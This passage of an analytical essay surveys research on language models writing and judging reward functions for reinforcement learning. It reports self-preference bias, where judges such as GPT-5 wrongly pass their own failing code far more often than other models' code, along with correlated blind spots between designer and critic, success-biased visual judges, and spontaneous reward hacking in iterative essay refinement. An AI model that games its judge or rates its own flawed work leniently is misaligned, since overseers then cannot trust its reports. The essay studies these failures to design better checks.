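Stronger models still have trouble finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, many of them open-ended, and scored the answers against checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points over five rounds without guidance, reaching 31.3%, and GPT-5 reached 29.1%. When the prompt listed the checklist items that an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. This feedback is very generous because it names the exact criteria used for scoring, but the result suggests that these models can usually fix a fault once someone points it out.

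A second pass helps more when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with logic puzzles in which a model assigns true or false to variables so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, Haiku fell from 35.0% to 34.5% because its new mistakes slightly outnumbered its corrections. In a word-association game, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse.

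This suggests dividing the work of critiquing rewards, because checking a block name against a list, as in the "magma" case, resembles the logic puzzles, while predicting that an agent will look away from lava to avoid a penalty does not. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with extra independent answers, so their gains could partly come from the extra computation.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made that comparison for small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It matched the amount of text each method generated and used majority voting over independent answers as the baseline. Across 36 comparisons on mathematics, no method reliably beat voting, and in ten the method did reliably worse. With the largest model, Self-Refine trailed voting by 3.6 and 6.3 points on the two tests. Another method let the model retry only if it judged its answer wrong, and the smallest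 model never retried because it judged every answer correct.

A critique can still improve a revision. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a separate critique step to refinement raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on one mathematics competition from 27.5% to 32.5%. Both findings can be true, because a critique may improve a revision even when a fresh answer would have used the same computation better. *Critique-RL* (2025) and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model specifically to criticise can also improve its judgements in mathematics.

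Majority voting doesn't transfer directly to reward design, because the candidate programs are all different and there are no matching answers to count. Choosing between drafts usually takes a training run for each, so a fair comparison gives critique and extra attempts the same amount of training. A critique that takes little compute could therefore be worthwhile even if it only slightly improved the next draft.

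The closest parallel comes from systems that search for better programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method sampled independent programs from a model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Seeing earlier code may therefore help even without a critique of it.

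## Who judges success when no outside measure exists?

With a reliable success metric, a system can discard any reward revision that makes the agent perform worse. Many requests have no such metric. Someone may want a car that races with good sportsmanship, or a robot that pushes a package gently, and have no formula for either. A language model can write a metric or compare the trained agents itself, but then the same model interprets the request, writes the reward and decides whether the result is good.

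This is the hardest case because the same model writes both the reward and Score, the success metric. A high Score may mean that the agent does what the person wanted, or that the model misread the request and wrote a metric that fits its misreading. More training runs won't resolve this, because every run is measured by the same Score. People could compare the agents instead, as they do in a system called REvolve, but the human work then grows with the number of rewards.

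### Metrics written from a task description

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduces LEARN-Opt, which comes closest to doing without an outside measure. A person supplies a written description of the robot and a one-sentence objective, such as making a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible. Unlike Eureka, LEARN-Opt uses neither the simulator's source code nor a human-written metric.

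In each of five rounds, the model writes eight reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the system records the trained agents' behaviour as a table of numbers. After the first batch, the model also builds its own way of judging them:

1. A planner prompt asks the model to work out what good behaviour would look like and propose a metric in words.
2. A coder prompt asks it to turn the metric into a Python function, which runs on the recorded data.
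3. A second coder prompt asks for a function that ranks the candidates by the result.

The two functions make one "analyser". LEARN-Opt builds three analysers in separate passes, and the reward with the most votes goes forward. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, for all of these steps. The vote protects against a poor metric in one analyser, but not against the same misinterpretation of the task in all three. Later rounds reuse the same analysers, so the standard can't drift as the rewards change, but an early misinterpretation lasts for the whole search.

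To check LEARN-Opt's results, the researchers wrote their own metric for each of five tasks and hid it from the system. Eureka used these metrics during its search, which should have given it an advantage. The researchers ran each system ten times per task, then trained agents on every final reward with four random seeds not used in the search.

| Task and human metric | Original reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
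|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (squared angle error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Hover a quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Run as an ant (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Run as a humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| Open a cabinet drawer (share of steps with the drawer open) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

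LEARN-Opt's best run beat the simulator's original reward on four of five tasks and Eureka's best run on three. The average run of either system was worse than the original reward on all five. Runs also varied a lot. For the ant, LEARN-Opt's average speed was 5.30, with a standard deviation of 2.50.

The researchers conclude that a user should run the system many times and keep the best result, but they used the hidden human metric to identify the best of their ten runs. A user without a metric would have to choose among ten finished rewards some other way, and the experiments don't show that the analysers could make that choice. The average column is a better guide to what that user would get.

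Another version of LEARN-Opt used the human metrics in place of the analysers. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet results barely changed, and pole balancing got worse. On some tasks, then, the main drawback of a self-written metric was that more runs went wrong.

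The researchers also checked the analysers directly by comparing the candidate they chose with the one the human metric would have chosen, using 150 sets of past results from three of the tasks. Agreement rose with the number of analysers up to three, then levelled off. It fell when each analyser used more metrics.

A single metric may have been enough because each of these tasks has one obvious quantity to measure, which good sportsmanship does not. The task descriptions also gave strong hints. The pole description defines "upright" as an angle of zero, which is already most of the metric. The researchers adapted the descriptions from existing documentation and the simulator's source code, so people had still partly defined success.

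### Comparing agents in a racing game

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma (not the Ma of Eureka), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to produce good sportsmanship in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", was deliberately vague. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

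In each round, GPT-4o describes the parts of a reward in words, then writes the code and chooses the weights. It sees a commented list of the game's variables but not the game's code. The system collects ten reward functions this way, keeps five and trains an agent on each.

GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of agents, which makes ten comparisons. It receives up to three minutes of driving by each agent, cut into 15-second clips, with both the video frames and numerical data from the game. It describes matching clips side by side, and a language model reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no ties allowed. A Bradley–Terry model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking by giving each agent a strength s, so that

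P(agent i beats agent j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

One of the authors then watches the agent that GPT-4o picked as the best and writes comments on what is still wrong with its driving. The next prompt presents these comments to GPT-4o as "ground truth", along with the winning code and its training statistics.

A filter chooses which five of the ten rewards to train on. Like CARD, it scores old driving with each new reward, but it then measures how often those scores agree with GPT-4.1's earlier verdicts. A reward that agrees with 24 of 30 verdicts gets (2 × 24 − 30) ÷ 30 = 0.6, and one that agrees only as often as chance gets about 0. The filter predicted later results reliably only with about 100 verdicts. A run collected 40, ten in each of four rounds, so Ma and colleagues think the filter probably contributed little.

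The final test used outside measures again. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The table shows ten runs of each version.

| | Five rewards per round, human comments | One reward per round, human comments | Five rewards per round, no human comments |
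|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549. A language model can therefore take one vague sentence and write a reward that trains a superhuman racing agent. But without a person's comments, seven in ten runs ended with a car that broke the limits.

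Ten people who knew the game watched videos of a sample of the pairs GPT-4.1 had compared and judged them too. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, so its comparisons were not obviously the problem. Most of that agreement came from the numerical data, since GPT-4.1 reached 71.5% with the data alone and 63.0% with the video alone.

A judge can rank agents well and still approve a bad one, because a comparison only shows which agent is better. If all five cars leave the track, GPT-4.1 still has to name a winner, but a person watching that car can note in writing that it leaves the track.

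The experiment may also understate how well a model could do in the person's place. The language model that supplied the comments was prompted to describe the driving without judging whether it was good or bad, so the drop from ten acceptable agents to three reflects the lack of an explicit verdict as well as the absence of a human.

### Breaking an instruction into parts

Even a correct success metric may cover only part of a request. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka's humanoid threw its package, and they built the Reward Design Agent to check the rest of the instruction. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven, including walking to the box, placing both hands on its rear face and pushing it forward. The reward code has a component for each subtask, scaled from 0 to 1 and then weighted.

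After training, GPT-5 examines images from three attempts by each agent and the reward values at the moments shown. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and a written reason. The reward with the highest average score is kept. GPT-5 then rewrites one subtask if necessary and revises the code to fix the faults it found.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and rewrote it to require continuous contact with both hands. The new code multiplied the reward for pushing by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot earns a tenth of the full pushing reward, whereas averaging the scores would give it half.

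Early in the search, the agent already delivered the package in every test, but its alignment score was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68. GPT-4.1 produces this score by rating videos of the trained agent from 1 to 5 on how well each follows the instruction. The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, and used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias. The success rate comes from each benchmark's own test.

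| | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | Success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but completed the tasks less often. Lee and colleagues added the agent's parts to Eureka one by one on two tasks, delivering a package and plugging in a charger. Adding visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks then raised alignment by only 0.02 but raised success from 0.83 to 1.00. These averages are rough because each task had three seeds, and in the main experiment the full system plugged in the charger in only 67% of tests.

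The Reward Design Agent also relies partly on an outside measure. Its prompts include the benchmark's success condition, and GPT-5 receives the success rate when it revises the code. Only the choice of the winning reward depends on the visual score alone.

### Can the visual judge be trusted?

The results for individual tasks give some reason for doubt. In a humanoid task where the robot has to score a basket, the Reward Design Agent's policies received a perfect alignment score of 1.00, although the benchmark recorded no successful attempts. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Eureka's policies succeeded in 33% of attempts and received 0.50. Without this task, the Reward Design Agent's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

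The charger task shows a smaller version of the same problem, with perfect alignment but 67% success. To count as plugged in, the charger must be within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to see in a video.

Other models have similar trouble. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot had succeeded at its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none got above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact.

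When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and more reasoning didn't remove this bias. Cropping the images to the relevant part improved the best model by only 2.4 percentage points. A bias toward success is bad for reward design because a search keeps whichever agent scores highest, so it will tend to select agents whose failures look like successes.

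Training a model to recognise robot success helps in familiar conditions. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by a type of robot it had trained on. For attempts from labs or robots it had not seen, Chen measured how often a model scored a random success higher than a random failure. The trained model did so 89.0% of the time, and the version without this training 90.0%. A trained judge could therefore be useful to someone who works with one robot and has labelled recordings of it, but the judge would need to be tested again for a new robot.

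### Reconciling the request with the success test

Another approach keeps a written success test but uses a model to check it against the task description. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, point out that a user often writes the description while an expert writes the code that tests for success, and their goals may differ.

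Before the search starts, one copy of GPT-4 reads the task description and the success code, then rewrites the description in a fixed format. The format covers the robot and objects, the goal state of each object, the starting conditions, and what may happen after the goal is reached. A second copy of GPT-4 writes the reward from this new description and never sees the success code. If a task has no success code, the first copy writes it, using the description and code of another task in the same simulator as an example.

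This makes the metric explicit before any agent trains, so a person can read and correct a few lines of code. It also keeps the reward designer from copying the test. But when a model removes a contradiction between the task description and the test, it may change the wrong one. Suppose a user asks for a gentle push and the expert's code checks only the package's final position. The model could resolve the mismatch by adding a speed limit to the test or by dropping "gently" from the description. The fixed format lists goal states and starting conditions but has no obvious place to specify how the robot should move.

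On 20 tasks with two robot hands, the whole system did better than Eureka on nine, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. When Heng and colleagues added only the reconciliation step to their baseline, the results improved marginally, so most of the gain seems to come from other parts of the system, such as a table that records how often each variable has appeared in earlier rewards and how well those rewards did. The comparison with Eureka doesn't measure how often a success test written by GPT-4 is correct, which is the important question when no expert has written one.

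### Fitting a reward to the model's own ranking

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) observe in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* that language models choose numbers badly but can often tell which of two attempts is better. GPT-4 writes a reward function with adjustable weights, and an agent trains on it. GPT-4 then ranks up to ten recorded attempts from a text summary of each. The current reward function ranks the same attempts, and where the two rankings differ, an algorithm adjusts the weights to match GPT-4's ranking.

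For example, a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, and its reward adds a score for being close to the handle to a score for pulling. These numbers are made up:

| Attempt | Closeness | Pull | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holds the handle | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: pulls, and slips a little | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The first reward prefers A. GPT-4 prefers B, because the drawer moved. Raising the weight on pulling from 1 to 3 makes the rankings agree. The real algorithm allows for some mistakes in GPT-4's ranking by treating each preference as a probability:

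P(B preferred to A) = e^(βR(B)) ÷ (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

With β = 0.9, the value Zeng and colleagues used, the change in weights raises this probability from 0.46 to 0.54. The algorithm searches for weights that make GPT-4's preferences as a whole more probable, and accepts new weights only if they reduce the number of disagreements.

Sometimes the rankings agree but the agent still fails. If its success rate is below a threshold, GPT-4 suggests which reward weights to raise or lower, and the algorithm searches in that direction while preserving the ranking. That threshold uses the benchmark's success metric, so the method still needs an outside measure to detect when agreement isn't enough.

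The adjusted rewards did about as well as expert-written ones on five of six robot-arm tasks and better on the sixth, pushing a chair. On that task, the success rate was 69% with GPT-4's original reward, 74% after fitting the ranking alone, 76% with GPT-4's suggestions alone, and 84% with both. The standard deviations were 10 to 16 points over five seeds, so the gain from fitting the ranking alone could be noise.

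### Why agreement isn't proof

Zeng and colleagues give two examples of GPT-4 ranking a robot's attempts incorrectly. In the first, five attempts differed in how close the robot's hand got to a drawer, and GPT-4 ranked the closest, at a distance of 0.0168, fourth, behind one at 0.0589. In the second, GPT-4 interpreted "open the cabinet drawer" to mean that a drawer is either open or closed. It ranked a drawer pulled out by 0.0088 above one pulled out by 0.0651 because the robot's hand was better aligned with the first. A reward fitted to this ranking would match GPT-4's judgment but teach the robot to pull less. Changing the request to say "as much as possible" helped, but a person had to notice the problem first.

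The general point takes one line of mathematics. Let D be the share of pairs of attempts that two rankings put in a different order. If R is the reward's ranking, L the language model's and H the ranking the person would give, then

D(R, H) ≤ D(R, L) + D(L, H)

Self-alignment reduces D(R, L), the disagreement between the reward and the language model, but not D(L, H), the disagreement between the model and the person. Once R and L match exactly, the reward is wrong on the same pairs as the model. In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4.1 disagreed with people on about 26% of pairs, so a reward that matched its rankings exactly would disagree with them just as often. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since the people disagreed with each other on 21% of pairs.

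Checking for agreement is still useful because it can reveal that the code doesn't implement the model's intended goal. It caught this kind of error in the drawer example, where the weight on pulling was too low, but it can't reveal that the goal itself is wrong.

The two rankings also rely on the same information. The summaries that GPT-4 ranks contain only the variables used in the reward function, with their values at the last step of the attempt. In the package task, if the reward used only distance from the target, GPT-4 couldn't tell a push from a throw. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks in which the path matters.

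The systems leave different decisions to a model:

| System | Who writes the reward | Who writes the metric | Who makes the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN-Opt | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano | Three model-written analysers vote within each run; the researchers' hidden metrics identified the best of ten runs |
| Gran Turismo study | GPT-4o, with a person's comments after each round | Nobody during the search; GPT-4.1 compares pairs of agents | GPT-4.1 picks the winner; limits based on GT Sophy decide whether its driving is acceptable |
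| Reward Design Agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5 writes the subtasks; the benchmark supplies a separate success test | GPT-5 picks the winner from images; GPT-4.1 and the success test evaluate it |
| Heng and colleagues | GPT-4 | An expert, or a separate copy of GPT-4 if no success code exists | The success code |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4, with an algorithm adjusting the weights | The benchmark's designers; GPT-4 supplies the rankings used for fitting | The benchmark's success rate |

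## Why might a model approve its own flawed objective?

A model can approve a flawed reward for at least three reasons. It may not know enough to see the flaw, whoever wrote the code. It may be more lenient with its own work than with other models' work. Or it may have scored so many candidates that the top one is the one it overrates most. Hiding who wrote the code could reduce leniency but would not help with the other two problems.

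Hardly any experiments on these mechanisms had a model judge reward code. Most used exam questions, essays or medical answers, and a few used ordinary programs, which are the most similar to reward code. Research on reward design provides individual cases, such as the designer that read MiniGrid's "turn left" as a direction of travel, but little evidence of how often critics miss flaws in their own rewards.

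### When designer and critic make the same mistakes

Suppose a designer writes 100 reward functions and 30 of them are flawed. A critic wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, so 63 of those 70 pass. The number of flawed functions that pass depends on how many flaws the critic misses:

| | Critic misses 20% of flaws | Critic misses 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound functions approved | 63 | 63 |
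| Flawed functions approved | 6 | 24 |
| Flawed share of approved functions | 6 ÷ 69 = 8.7% | 24 ÷ 87 = 27.6% |

In general, if p is the share of functions that are flawed, m the share of flaws the critic misses and r the share of sound functions it rejects, the flawed share after approval is

pm ÷ [pm + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The first critic reduces the share of flawed rewards from 30% to about 9%. The second barely changes it. The second critic would still appear to be working, because it rejects 13 functions, presumably with reasons, but seven of those functions are sound.

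A model might, for example, find 80% of the bugs that a person planted in some code but only 20% of the flaws in code it wrote itself, because the mistaken assumptions that caused those flaws also affect its critique. A test with planted bugs would then make self-critique look much safer than it is.

Multiple-choice questions give the clearest measurements of shared errors, since two models that miss a question can choose the same wrong option or different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

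Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This judge gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched its own. Similarly, a critic that misreads an action number would approve reward code containing the same mistake.

Newer tests in other subjects found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

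Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in judging itself. Models had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that each err with probability e and have an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

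With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the chance that both judges are wrong is 4.8%, compared with 0.64% for independent judges. So when one of these judges is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time. If a critic missed 60% of a designer's flaws, 22% of the approved rewards in the example above would be flawed. The 60% figure comes from judgments of text, so it's only a rough guide to reward code. But those judges were models built by three different companies, and there is even less reason to expect independent errors when the critic and the designer are the same model.

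Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. For n judges, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Their three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

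### Could the overlap have an innocent explanation?

Judges may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, or because the reference answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the errors of weaker models, and after they adjusted for it, the average correlation between pairs of leading models stayed at about 0.47. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation on that dataset. Wrong reference answers are harder to rule out. As judges improve, more of their remaining "errors" may be correct judgments scored against a wrong reference, and judges would naturally agree on those.

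There is also a difference between making a mistake and failing to notice it. A model might write a bad line and still recognise the problem when asked to check it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured how much more often an answer is correct once a verifier has accepted it:

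verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the reward example, the critic that misses 20% of flaws raises the share of sound functions from 70% to 91%, a gain of about 21 percentage points. The critic that misses 80% raises it by about 2 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. This is fairly direct evidence for shared blind spots, though it comes from problems with definite answers.

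One harmless reason that self-checking brings only a small gain is that some models already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with only 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Once a model has corrected the mistakes it can find, a second check has few left to catch. A reward designer that reasons at length may therefore get little from self-critique even when its first draft is good, but the flaws that remain are ones it has already failed to notice.

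### Do models favour their own work?

A model may also approve its own flawed objective because of self-preference, which means it judges its own code more leniently than equally good code by another model. This differs from sharing the designer's blind spot, which makes a model miss the flaw no matter who wrote the code.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the idea of self-preference prominent in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Language models compared news summaries they had written with summaries by other models and by people, and tended to favour their own. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, self-preference grew.

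A model that writes good answers should often prefer its own. To separate deserved preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the large model Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

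But when the model's own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because its answer was seldom wrong. On programming problems, when a large model's program failed and another model's worked, the large model preferred its own roughly 50–75% of the time. The relevant rate for a critic reviewing its own flawed reward is how often a model prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong.

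Even that rate may not show favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and so may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by taking comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. If the judge gives the replacement about the same probability of being the better answer as it gave its own, authorship isn't the cause.

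Their re-test covered four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. These are some examples:

| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally unsuccessful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general requests | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
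| Qwen2.5 32B, general requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The control changes the explanation for why a model might approve its own flawed objective more than it changes the risk that it will. The Qwen2.5 7B judge still assigns a 38% chance that its own worse answer is the better one, and that figure would be nearly as high if another model had written the answer. Removing the author's name would therefore do little to fix such a critic.

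### The closest evidence to reward code

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favor their own programs when judging them. They converted 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems into yes-or-no criteria. A judge model decided whether a program met each criterion, and they checked its answers against the real test results. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models.

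GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 25. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, too close to 1 to indicate a bias in either direction.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Both results can be true if it rarely passes other models' failing code. For example, if it wrongly passed 2% of that code (an invented figure), a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 40% of its own failing code. Someone who tested GPT-5 on code from many models would see high accuracy and might not notice how poorly it judged its own code.

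I would still hesitate to attribute the whole ratio to favouritism. GPT-5's own failures probably involve the details it finds hardest, while a weaker model's bugs may be obvious to it. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but this ratio isn't based on failures matched one by one, as the re-test by Roytburg and colleagues was. Either cause leads a reward critic to the same bad approval.

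Unit tests are also easier to judge than rewards, because the judge only has to work out what the code does, not what an agent will learn from it.

### Does the judge need to know who wrote it?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about why a model might approve its own flawed objective. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers from all eight. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Explicit knowledge of which model wrote an answer didn't explain the difference.

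In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the researchers hid who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, regardless of who had actually made it.

One possible explanation for both results is that models recognise their own writing style, which is present in a medical answer but not in a selection. Reward code has comments, variable names and a typical structure, so removing the author's name might not hide its origin. The origin is even more obvious to a critic that works in the same conversation as the designer, because its context contains the whole history of writing the code.

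More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at length before the verdict chose their own wrong answers less often. But Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of a benefit after adding their control, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test.

### Why the best score is partly luck

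A judge with no bias towards anyone can still mislead a search. Suppose it gives each candidate a score

S = Q + E

where Q is the candidate's real quality and E is the judge's error. Measure both from their averages, so that an average candidate has Q = 0 and E = 0. Assume that Q and E are independent and follow the same bell curve, which gives them equal variance.

Suppose a candidate has a score of 2, which is the sum of its quality and the error. Since quality and error have the same distribution, the expected contribution of each is 1. On average, half of the apparent gain is therefore error, and this is as true of the winner as of any other candidate with that score.

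The table gives expected values for the winner of a search, in standard deviations of real quality:

| Candidates | Winner's judged gain | Real gain | Error | Real gain if the judge made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.97 |

Choosing by a noisy score is still worthwhile, since the real gain rises with every row, but the overstatement rises too. In a search through 400 candidates, the measured gain is 4.20 and the real gain is 2.10.

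With unequal variances, the share of the gain that comes from error is

Var(E) ÷ [Var(Q) + Var(E)]

As candidate reward functions become more alike, error makes up more of the winner's apparent gain. If late revisions only adjust coefficients and the spread in real quality falls to half the spread in error, then error accounts for 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 80%, of that gain.

Measuring the winning reward function again, as Eureka does in its final evaluation, removes random error. Getting a second score from the same model may not help in the same way, because a model that misread the request once, as GPT-4 did with the cabinet drawer, will probably misread it again.

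The calculation also assumes that error is unrelated to quality. Under that assumption, a longer search always improves quality somewhat, so the calculation can't explain cases where quality falls. For quality to fall, something must raise the score while lowering quality, such as a bonus that keeps an agent walking in circles. Self-critique could encourage this, because a designer that shares the judge's misconceptions will tend to write reward functions that the judge overrates.

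### Essays that improved only on paper

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports a widening gap between a model's scores and human ratings. Pan, He and colleagues started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4.

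The models and 23 human raters used the same scoring guide. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and the human ratings fell in the final round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined.

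The writer revised each version to follow the judge's comments. This pushed the revisions toward versions the judge would overrate, much as picking a winner from many candidates would have.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier versions or comments also scored each essay, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when the writer and the judge saw the same amount of conversation history. When they saw different amounts, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. GPT-3.5 could evidently judge these essays about as people did, but it stopped doing so inside the shared conversation, which complicates the idea that a model simply can't see its own faults.

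With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, and essay quality is much more subjective than whether an agent reaches a goal. For reward design, I would take from this that a critic should not read the designer's whole argument before giving a score. A fresh context is easy to provide, but it doesn't correct the model's false beliefs.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

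A model can also use its judgments as the reward for its own training. Those judgments then affect its weights, so training can reinforce any error the model makes consistently when judging.

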